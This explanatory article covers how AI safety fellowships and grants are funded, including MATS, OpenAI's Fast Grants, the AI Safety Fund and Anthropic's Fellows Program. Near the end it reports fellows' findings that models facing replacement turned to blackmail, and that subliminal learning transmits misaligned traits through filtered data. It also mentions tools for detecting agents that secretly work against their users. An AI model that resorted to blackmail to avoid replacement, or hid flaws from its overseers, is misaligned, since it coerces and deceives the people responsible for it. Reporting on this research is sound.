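# AI safety fellowships and grants paid for by AI companies

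## How AI safety training was paid for before the labs stepped in

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. People enter the field through courses, fellowships and first grants, and for most of the field's short history philanthropists paid for nearly all of these. Since late 2023, the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have also paid for some of them. OpenAI started with a round of grants to outside researchers. Anthropic set up its own fellowship, and OpenAI later did the same. Several labs now also give money, computing credits or staff time to programs run by other organisations.

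The value of lab funding depends mostly on whether it makes training steadier and whether it ties new researchers to the priorities of companies whose products they may later need to criticise. Both questions are hard to answer without knowing how the older funding system worked and how unstable it could be.

### What a fellowship provides

A research fellowship gives someone a few months to work on a supervised project. Fellows usually get a living stipend, a compute budget (money or credits for computing power), a mentor who already works in the field, and a desk near other people doing similar work.

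The largest of these is MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. No lab runs it. For the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects, or $8,000 for non-technical projects, including policy. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. The terms have improved quickly since summer 2026, two cohorts earlier, when MATS paid $15,000 for the whole 12 weeks, with $12,000 of compute.

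Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, argues that the realistic alternative to the program for a junior person is to apply for a grant, move to a city where safety researchers live, and hope that one of them answers an email. He is defending his own program, and he concedes that an outside analysis would be worth more than his. But the demand for places suggests that applicants see it much as he does. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants when Kidd wrote. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's survey and application data, reports about 120 offers for about 2,200 applicants by summer 2026, or roughly 5.5%.

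In the same analysis, alumni who explained how MATS had helped them named research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. Most of the answers other than skill are about being known to people already in the field and having one of them vouch for you. The respondents chose to reply and were probably the more successful alumni, so the counts are only a rough guide. If the counts are roughly right, a good part of a fellowship's value comes from whoever supplies the mentors.

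MATS counts 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. About 10% have co-founded a startup in the area. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, came out of the program. Its chief executive told Kidd and his colleagues that it almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

These figures come from the program itself, and an earlier survey gives some idea of how reliable they are. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS cohorts answered the program's questions about their careers, 46% of those eligible. Richards reported that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (roughly, getting models to do what people intend, and limiting the damage if they don't) and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Only one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities research, which aims to make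 models more capable. The full write-up from MATS lists three such people, two of whom replied too late to be included in the statistics. Alumni who had left the field seem less likely to have responded, so the share of all eligible alumni doing safety work was probably below 78%.

The 29% matter for funding because independent researchers have no employer and usually live on grants. When a fellowship ends, they need another funder.

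### A few donors, and then one fewer

AI safety training has never had many funders. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Coefficient Giving (2026) still names Good Ventures as its largest funder. Coefficient Giving has funded training at several stages. For example, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1.84 million for the 2022 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported PhD students.

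In its early years, MATS relied almost entirely on this money. It began in late 2021 as a two-month program, a collaboration between a student-focused initiative at Stanford and a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for it. The second cohort, in April 2022, got $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. For the third, that November, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 through BERI, and its other awards for the cohort, worth $1,538,000, went through a second charity, AI Safety Support. In about a year, Open Philanthropy's funding for a cohort had risen from $195,000 to more than $3.5 million.

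The Future Fund was another very large donor for most of 2022. Funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, it launched that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. By the summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled only about $20 million, so the fund gave much less to AI than its reputation might suggest, though these figures cover only its first few months.

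The Future Fund was unusual in giving more than 100 people, called regrantors, discretionary budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. They could recommend a grant to somebody they knew of, and the fund would typically review and approve it within 72 hours. This made funding very easy to get for newcomers with the right acquaintances. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Across all causes, 110 of their 168 grants were for less than $50,000, about enough for one person to try research for some months.

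FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than nine months after the launch, and the Future Fund ended with it.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller grantmaker that pays individuals to study or do research, mostly on AI risk. At the end of 2022 it raised its bar for making a grant because there was less money overall for projects of this kind. Under the new bar, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. Even so, by the middle of 2023 it had put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar while it looked for donors. On July 3, 2023, it had $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month.

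The fund would have been stretched even without FTX's collapse, because applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. It was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. To help it do so, Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

Open Philanthropy supported MATS's third cohort in the same month that FTX went bankrupt. It then recommended $1,240,840 in June 2023, on top of a separate grant through BERI, and another $2,641,368 that November. FTX's collapse therefore affected the pipeline unevenly. An established program with the right funder could keep growing, but the collapse seems to have been hardest on people who had finished a fellowship, or never got one, and needed a small grant from a fund that was itself short of cash.

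### How one donor's decision reaches a program

Relying on a supportive funder still carries risk. Up to 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded MATS grants about every six months, each covering one or two cohorts. It is hard to hire staff or sign a lease with such short-term funding. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy approved a grant of about $23.6 million over two years.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, which lists the nonprofit's donors, shows a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on July 23, 2025, almost exactly half of the two-year sum. An earlier award suggests that the funder's grants can be reliably matched to the payments MATS lists. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* reports two grants in June 2024 totaling $3,382,029, and MATS lists payments of $3,000,000 and $382,029 from the same donor that year, which add up to exactly that total.

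When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd estimated that each additional fellow costs $40,800. At that price, the grant's $11.8 million a year would pay for about 290 places, when MATS was taking 100 fellows twice a year. That figure is too high, because the cost of one more fellow leaves out much of the program's fixed cost, but it is the right order of magnitude. MATS did expand in 2026, moving from two cohorts a year to three and adding tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. Kidd was asking other donors to help pay for the expansion, so the grant does not fully explain it, but it is difficult to imagine the expansion happening without that grant.

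MATS depended heavily on Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which together gave about 96% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash it received in 2025. The next largest donor, BERI, gave $450,000. In 2024 MATS received about $6.2 million, about 65% of it from Coefficient Giving. A further 24% came through BERI, which had handled Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the program and may have been passing some of that money on. A struggling program could not easily turn to another funder, because other programs relied on the same source. In the first half of 2025 alone, Good Ventures awarded $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, $1.7 million to a summer fellowship called PIBBSS, and $955,000 to the ML4Good bootcamps. If the foundation lost its money or its interest, much of the training pipeline would lose funding at the same time.

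That is the best case for wanting the labs involved: they are rich, and their money comes from somewhere else.

### How lab money can arrive

Labs have four main routes for funding this work. One is to run a fellowship, paying and mentoring fellows for a fixed term without making them employees. Another is to make direct grants to researchers at universities or nonprofits, or to people working alone. A third is to pay into a pooled fund, in which one body decides who gets money from several donors. One such fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. After a second round of donors joined, the institute put the fund's total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also among the backers.

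The last route is to support an independent program with cash or with in-kind help such as staff mentoring, model access or computing credits. The AI companies on MATS's donor list gave only in-kind support. Anthropic gave credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave credits worth $100,000 in November 2025, and OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex worth about $120,000 in March 2026. Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, gave research grants with no stated value. The stated values total about $255,000, far less than the $20.9 million in cash.

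It would be a mistake to judge influence by the size of the cheque, however. A funder can shape research through four decisions, which can serve as points of control:

- who is selected
- what they study
- who mentors them
- what they publish, including when, and with what left out

A lab that runs its own fellowship can choose the fellows and their topics, supervise their work, and set conditions on publication. A lab that makes a direct grant chooses the recipient and the topic, and may attach conditions on publication, but the recipient normally works at another organization under someone else's supervision. In a pooled fund, no single donor chooses the grantees, though donors may still help decide what the fund is for.

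In independent programs, the people who pay and the people who decide can be entirely different. MATS first screens applicants centrally, with standardised tests for those who want to do empirical work. Applicants then apply to particular "streams", each with its own mentors and research agenda, and the mentors rank the people they would like to work with. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own. Some lab employees mentor at MATS, so they help decide who gets in and what they work on, even if their lab has never given the program any cash. Coefficient Giving, which pays for nearly everything, leaves those choices to MATS and its mentors, but it can decline to renew a grant, which would greatly reduce the number of fellows.

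## Late 2023 to 2025: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for outside researchers who wanted to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Its partner in the program was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI did not say how the two had split the cost, and Schmidt may well have paid half or more. The $10 million was a lot of money for the field, more than MATS received in all of 2024.

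The name came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up that July. The team worried that the usual way of making models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would stop working. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, which helps only as long as people can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably check whether the code was safe to run.

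### What OpenAI offered

University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. The stipend came to $6,250 a month, close to what MATS will pay in 2027. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Applications were due by February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

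OpenAI listed the topics that interested it most. One was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, perhaps well enough to build a lie detector for it. Another was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. The list also included honesty, resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning it uses. OpenAI said it would also consider other directions.

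The first topic on the list, weak-to-strong generalization, was the team's own research topic. Collin Burns, one of its researchers, described the work in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a few days before the launch. The team trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a language task with correct answers, and it got a little over 60% right. They then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. The small model represented human supervisors, and GPT-4 represented a future system more capable than they are.

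GPT-4 did clearly better than the small model that taught it instead of just copying its mistakes, though it did worse than when it learned from the correct answers. When the team rewarded GPT-4 during training for making confident predictions of its own, it could reach more than 80% accuracy with a teacher that had about 60%. The results were weaker on the kind of task that matters most for training chatbots, and Burns warned that future models may be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. But he thought outsiders could improve on the work quickly, partly because it didn't take much computing power.

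Burns also told his audience that OpenAI would give more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the team's paper, and $7 million in grants. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. This made the program noticeably less self-serving, because the prizes would have rewarded only work that extended OpenAI's own result, while the grants could fund work on any of the listed topics or on something else.

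### Light conditions

OpenAI told applicants in its FAQ that it expected only a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. It would invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its researchers and others in the field, and it planned to hold office hours. No grantee had to work under an OpenAI mentor, so the student fellowship was really a grant. OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it.

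Of the four points of control, OpenAI firmly held only the choice of who got the money. It had some influence over topics, because an applicant with no other information would sensibly propose something on the list. The program also paid only for technical research, so a person who wanted to study OpenAI's conduct rather than its models had little reason to apply. OpenAI had little influence through mentoring, and the expectation that grantees would publish favoured their independence. These terms suggest that OpenAI was not trying to direct the research closely.

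These are the terms OpenAI advertised, though, and grantees may have had other reasons to be careful. The Slack workspace put newcomers in touch with people who could later hire them or fund them again. How much that matters is unclear when the money has so few conditions.

### 50 grants for 2,700 proposals

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%, about a third of MATS's offer rate in summer 2026. The smallest award on offer was $100,000, so the applicants must have asked for at least $270 million in total, 27 times what was available. Many of the proposals were probably weak, since the program invited people who had never worked on alignment and kept the application short. But even if nine in ten were too weak to fund, OpenAI would have had money for fewer than one in five of the rest.

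The program also came at a useful time, because only months before, the Long-Term Future Fund had been putting good applications on hold for lack of cash. But OpenAI's grants were a poor replacement for that kind of money. OpenAI did not intend them for someone who needed $40,000 to try research for half a year, and 50 awards could not reach nearly as many people as the small grants the Future Fund's regrantors made in 2022.

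The University of Virginia received one of the 50 grants, worth $200,000. That is near the bottom of the advertised range, but it is the average if OpenAI divided the whole $10 million among 50 winners. Large awards must have been rare, because a single $2 million grant would have used a fifth of the budget and left the other 49 winners with an average of about $163,000. Under the advertised terms, the Virginia researchers owed OpenAI only a few short emails and a public result.

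Most of the other grants are difficult to trace. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant, along with support from Stanford Data Science, to an author with the initials RS. The paper covers technical work that could help people govern AI, which is some way from the topics OpenAI listed. This is consistent with OpenAI leaving its grantees alone, although the acknowledgement shows only that the grant supported the author, not that it paid for this paper. Two grantees are far too few to judge what the program produced.

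### The team disappears

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team three months after the deadline for grant applications. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in the same week of May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research weeks earlier. Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

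When OpenAI launched the team, it publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never got anything close to this. The team had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the total each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the trouble started before or after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But they all agreed that the team did not get the computing power it was promised, and Leike wrote publicly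 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

By these accounts, OpenAI did not keep its public pledge to its own staff, even though it had described the work as critical. This is awkward for anyone who relies on a lab's promises. An outside researcher with a signed award for a fixed sum may have been in a safer position than the people who ran the program, because a lab can change a budget at a quarterly review much more easily than it can change a grant agreement.

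The grants also depended unusually heavily on particular people. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote on his blog, For Our Posterity (2023), that he was excited to have made the program happen, and his name comes first among the 18 contributors on OpenAI's announcement. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had fired him for leaking by the time Sutskever and Leike, who led the team behind the grants, left. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Burns, who had presented the program's first research topic to outsiders, among a further group of departures. All four were gone within nine months of the launch.

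The team's subject had fallen out of favour as well. Kahn describes a statement in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers can run experiments on existing models, but the Fast Grants were for research on future models.

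If OpenAI kept to its timetable, winners heard by the middle of March 2024. Their first quarterly emails would have been due around June, by which time the team no longer existed. There is no sign that OpenAI cancelled any awards, but there seems to be no public record of whether it paid them all in full. Few people announce that a grant was paid as agreed, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way.

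OpenAI wrote in the FAQ that it hoped to continue the student fellowship "if this goes well". A second round would have needed a public call, but no record of one, for students or anybody else, has turned up. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, though it might have let the program lapse anyway, since it had promised nothing beyond the first year. Students whose fellowships ended in 2025 could not renew them, and OpenAI did not announce another fellowship for outside safety researchers until April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In the meantime, it had closed more of its safety teams.

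In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects of its own $10 million program (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The program focused on the science of testing and evaluating AI systems, so it did not simply replace the Fast Grants. But it does suggest that Schmidt was a more reliable partner than OpenAI, which had dissolved its Superalignment team.

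### A fund with eight donors

In October 2023, two months before the Fast Grants, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that year. The fund was about the same size as the Fast Grants but had a very different design. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial money at more than $10 million and named four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum has since described it as a $12 million fund.

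The companies had recently made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their models, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. The money was therefore mainly for evaluations, which test what a model can do, and for red teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

To keep some distance from the grantmaking, the companies had the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, run the fund. It was supported by an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies, independent experts, and people with grantmaking experience. The donors had much less direct control than OpenAI had over its own grants, but they still had some involvement.

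They had more influence over what people studied. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that the fund would support only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. Grantees could therefore test a model only after its release, not while the company was still deciding whether to release it, when a bad result would be most useful and most inconvenient. An innocent explanation is that outsiders usually can't get access to unreleased models. The rule also excluded research on hypothetical future systems, which the Fast Grants were meant to support.

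The later calls for proposals were also fairly specific. *AISF Biosecurity RFP* (2024), which Meridian issued under the name Meridian Prime, gave research objectives for each topic and a list of relevant papers. One objective was to measure how well a language model could help someone hide that they were making a biological threat. This detail would have helped researchers who already worked on such questions, but the Fast Grants would have been far more welcoming to a newcomer with an unusual idea.

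The fund was not really meant for newcomers. It supported researchers affiliated with universities, research institutions and startups, which left out people working alone. In the first round, in 2024, it invited particular grantees instead of holding an open call, and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. SecureBio used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could assist with bacterial weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reported in June 2025 that the release of the Nemesys prompts was waiting on a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. OpenAI had not mentioned such a limit on publication to its own grantees,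 but one is to be expected for material like this.

The second round was open to applicants, and UC Santa Cruz (2024) advertised it to its staff that December. The two priorities were biosecurity and cybersecurity, for which applications closed in January 2025. The fund also took proposals on testing AI agents and on synthetic content.

### The administrator runs out of money

On May 12, 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. The 28-year-old organisation worked mostly on issues such as climate, food systems and public health. The closure was unrelated to AI or the fund's donors, and the institute blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and worsening conditions for American nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September.

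The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and in November 2025 awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Having eight donors had helped, because no single company's reorganisation was likely to end the fund. OpenAI was one of the donors, but its upheaval in May 2024 did not visibly interrupt the fund. However, all eight had relied on the same administrator, and applicants waited about ten months for a decision. Meridian's closure probably caused some of the delay, but not all of it, because almost four months had already passed when Meridian made its announcement. Such a wait is an annoyance for a university lab, but for a junior researcher who needs a salary it has much the same effect as a rejection.

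The donors originally hired an outside body to run the grants, which kept the fund separate from the companies. Two years later that separation had ended, and the labs' own association, the Forum, was running the grants. The Forum is a nonprofit, but its members are firms that build or deploy frontier models, and its six board members are executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them in policy jobs. The change may not have been planned, since the Forum was the obvious organisation to step in.

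Little in the second round suggests that the labs used this position to protect themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the recipients were chosen from more than 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, funded to develop tools that detect AI agents secretly working against their users, and the University of Illinois, funded to measure how dangerous agents could be in cyberattacks. Both projects could easily produce results that embarrass a lab. SecureBio and Nemesys won again. However, Meridian had issued the calls before the Forum took over, so this round is weak evidence of what the Forum will choose when it also sets the topics.

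If the fund had $12 million and spent $9.2 million on the two rounds, about $2.8 million remained before running costs, and possibly less, since the Forum's executive director has written of allocating more than $10 million. The Forum says the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks, whereas the fund's original purpose was to support and expand the whole field. The narrower aim is probably sensible with so little money, because another open call would draw a great many applications for perhaps half a dozen grants. But the narrower aim also makes the fund even less useful to people entering the field, and it leaves the Forum, which is the labs' association, to decide which bottlenecks are urgent. A copy of the Forum's page *AI Safety Fund* saved in August 2026 still listed only the two rounds.

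## December 2024 to 2026: the Anthropic Fellows Program

By December 2024, seven months after Jan Leike left OpenAI, Anthropic had listed him as a mentor for its own new Fellows Program. Anthropic's list of mentors for 2026 included Collin Burns, another former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The Anthropic Fellows Program has little else in common with OpenAI's Fast Grants. Anthropic pays fellows to spend several months on questions its researchers want answered, and those researchers mentor them. The fellows are not Anthropic employees, though many have later taken jobs there.

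### From a pilot to 200 fellows

For the pilot, Anthropic wanted 10 to 15 people to work full-time for six months from mid-March 2025, and offered each of them $2,100 a week and benefits. It also budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for research, mostly for compute and data produced by people. Over 26 weeks, this comes to $54,600 in stipend and $60,000 in research funding per fellow, so stipends and research for a full group of 15 would have cost about $1.7 million.

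Anthropic said it started the program because the field needed a larger pool of researchers and because supporting newcomers could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". Its staff had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and several staff members had started out as outside collaborators themselves. The pilot made this kind of collaboration a formal program with a salary and a deadline. Anthropic did not promise anyone a job, but it told applicants that strong work might show they would be a good fit at the company.

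After the pilot, Anthropic asked applicants for at least two months of full-time work and ideally six. By January 2026, it had fixed the length at four months, with a possible extension, and had raised the stipend to $3,850 a week (about $200,000 a year) and the compute budget to about $15,000 a month. It then ran several cohorts a year, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. More than nine in ten of them joined after the first cohort, unless that cohort was much larger than planned.

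### Getting in

Applicants need to program fluently in Python and have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. They do not need a PhD, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. Anthropic says it cares much more about whether someone can carry out research than about credentials, and that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well.

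The selection process in Anthropic's March 2026 posting starts with a written application and a reference check, followed by technical tests and interviews, and then a research discussion. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, handled the applications.

Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career engineers and scientists who wanted to change fields. The audience has since broadened. In September 2026, the careers office at the University of Southern California's engineering school recommended the program to students about to graduate (USC Viterbi, 2026).

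*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), an online directory, lists an acceptance rate of about 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications. It credits the figure to a "roadmap" posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. Anthropic's own announcements and postings don't include the number of applicants, so the figure has no official source.

A rate of 1.6% on 2,000 applications means 32 places, which would make sense for one cohort but not for the whole program. At the same rate, 200 fellows would have needed 12,500 applications. The directory is also partly out of date, since it still gives MATS's summer 2026 stipend for the January 2027 cohort. The 1.6% is therefore only good enough to show roughly that the program is very selective, perhaps about as selective as Fast Grants, which funded 1.9% of proposals.

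### Four months of work

Successful applicants do not arrive with a project. Anthropic's researchers "pitch" their ideas to the new fellows, who choose among them and then shape the project together with the mentor. The topics in Anthropic's safety posting include:

- scalable oversight
- interpretability
- control, and resistance to hostile inputs
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it
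- AI welfare, or whether models have interests that matter morally

Fellows work 40 hours a week for four months, from a shared workspace or from home. Fellows in the pilot had a weekly research meeting with their mentors and could reach them on Slack between meetings. Mentors visit the shared workspaces, but fellows do not normally work in Anthropic's offices.

Fellows also work mostly without Anthropic's internal systems. For the pilot, Anthropic said that all projects would use open-source models and public APIs, the interfaces through which any paying customer can send requests to a model. By 2026 it said that fellows would "primarily" use such outside tools, which leaves room for exceptions. Other researchers can repeat work that relies only on public tools, and Anthropic has few trade secrets to protect in it. But fellows have less chance to study what only a lab can see, such as an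 unreleased model or its training data.

Fellows aim to finish with a public output, typically a paper. In the pilot, Anthropic hoped every fellow would be first or co-first author of one.

### How much Anthropic decides

Anthropic has strong control over selection, topics and mentoring, which are three of the four points of control. OpenAI had strong control only over selection in its Fast Grants.

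The selection criteria have moved towards recruitment. In the pilot announcement, Anthropic sought people who were excited about doing safety research full-time at any organization after the fellowship. It has since listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic as one of several signs of a good fit. Plenty of people with doubts about the company probably apply anyway, but someone who would never work for a frontier lab could reasonably take this as a hint to go elsewhere.

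Fellows can choose among projects that Anthropic's staff pitch, and can change a project once they have it. Anthropic describes the projects as aligned with its overall research priorities. A fellow who hoped to study whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, for example, would have to find a mentor at Anthropic who wanted to supervise the work.

Fellows seem to have the most freedom in publishing their work. Anthropic wants the work to be public, and none of its postings mentions a review before a paper comes out. However, fellows may sign agreements with terms that aren't in the postings, and a mentor who is also a co-author has a say in the text even without a formal rule. The record so far is encouraging, because one project produced results that a company using its fellowship mainly for publicity would have been tempted to withhold. Fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies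 where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Anthropic reports that models from several labs turned to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals.

### What a fellow costs

At $3,850 a week, the stipend comes to about $67,000 over four months, which is a little over 17 weeks. (*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a little more than $65,000, the total for 17 whole weeks.) Compute at $15,000 a month adds $60,000, so the direct cost is roughly $127,000 per fellow.

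This leaves out benefits, desks, administration and the mentors' time, which is probably the largest of these. Anthropic's late-2026 residency for senior people from other technical fields will pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which gives some idea of what experienced researchers cost. If a mentor earns as much and spends half a day a week on each fellow, that adds $12,000 to $17,000 for each fellow over the four months. Mentoring also slows the mentors' own research, which may matter more to Anthropic than the salary.

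Multiplying $127,000 by 200 fellows gives about $25 million, two and a half times the whole budget of the Fast Grants. This is only a rough total. The pilot's lower stipend of $2,100 a week makes surprisingly little difference, because those fellows stayed for six months and so cost about $115,000 each. The bigger uncertainties are elsewhere:

- Some fellows in 2025 may have stayed for only two months, and others have had extensions.
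- The compute budget is money a fellow can spend, and many projects probably use less.
- Fellows in Britain received £2,310 a week, which was worth noticeably less than $3,850.
- Some of the 200 may still have been in the middle of their fellowships when Anthropic counted them.

The real figure could easily be $5 million higher or lower. Even the low end would be close to the total cash MATS received in 2025.

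The cost per fellow is still rising. Anthropic's newest posting, for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, offers $4,615 a week in the United States, up 20%, and £3,440 in Britain, up almost half. If the other fellows get the same, as they did under the old rate, the US stipend will be about $80,000 for four months and the direct cost per fellow about $140,000. That stipend is $20,000 a month, about three times what MATS will pay.

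### Papers, offers and hires

Anthropic has published at least six similar-looking figures about what fellows go on to do, so it is easy to quote the wrong one.

| Share of fellows | What they did | Which fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Produced papers | The first cohort |
| Over 65% | Published work from the fellowship | All fellows since early 2025, more than 200 people |
| Over 40% | Joined Anthropic full-time | The first cohort |
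| Over 40% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts", as of March 2026 |
| 25 to 50% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts", as of May and June 2026 |
| Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | Past cohorts, as of autumn 2026 |

The higher figures for papers and hires come from an Anthropic page about the first cohort. If that cohort was the planned size, "over 40%" means five to seven people, and each person changes the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Anthropic also picked these fellows first, for a small program where each could expect a lot of attention. It would be a mistake to apply their results to the 185 or more fellows who followed.

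In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in its "previous cohorts" had produced papers. By June, it was attributing the same figure to "one of our earlier cohorts", which is more careful and is consistent with the page about the first cohort.

Producing a paper is easier than publishing one, since an unpublished draft could count, so the drop from 80% to 65% does not show that the program got worse. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and someone who finished in the summer of 2026 might well have had a paper on the way that autumn. The 65% figure therefore probably understates how many of these fellows will eventually publish, and 80% probably overstates the share who publish in a typical cohort.

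Fellows can turn down offers, so a cohort's hiring rate, the share who join the lab that paid for their fellowship, can't be higher than the share who received offers. This helps explain the range of 25 to 50%. If only a quarter of a cohort got offers, at most a quarter joined Anthropic, so if the average across past cohorts is above 35%, other cohorts must have had much higher hiring rates. Hiring seems to have varied a lot between cohorts, perhaps with how many people Anthropic's safety teams needed at the time.

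Anthropic's latest hiring rate, a little over a third, is the best single figure for the program as a whole. That would be perhaps 50 to 70 hires, depending on how many of the 200 fellows had finished. At $127,000 per fellow, Anthropic has spent about $360,000 in direct costs for each one it hired. This would be expensive if recruiting were the only purpose, though labs compete hard for researchers, and a company surely learns more about a candidate from four months of joint work than from a day of interviews. Anthropic also gets the research, including that of the fellows who leave.

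The biggest gap in the figures is what happens to fellows who leave. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organisations, but gives no number. If the phrase is literally true, more than 70% of past fellows are working on safety somewhere, which would be close to the 75% that MATS reports for its alumni. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this. Neither program has a comparison group, and people who get through such a selective process would often have entered the field anyway.

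### Three results

Anthropic naturally promotes its fellows' best work, so the well-known papers are a poor guide to the average project, though they show what four months with a good mentor can lead to.

The program's most surprising result is probably subliminal learning, the work of fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le with several colleagues. Anthropic lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. In the experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers unrelated to owls, and the researchers train a "student" model on those numbers. The student then shows the same preference. According to Anthropic, misaligned behaviour passes from teacher to student in the same way, even when the researchers rigorously filter the data.

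The effect appears only when the teacher and student started as copies of the same base model. This suggests that the numbers carry the preference in a form that only a closely related model can pick up, so a person reading them would find nothing wrong. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. If the older model has a hidden flaw, removing every bad example from its output may not keep the flaw out of the new model. One possible precaution is to generate the data with a model from a different family, though a developer may have good reasons to prefer its own.

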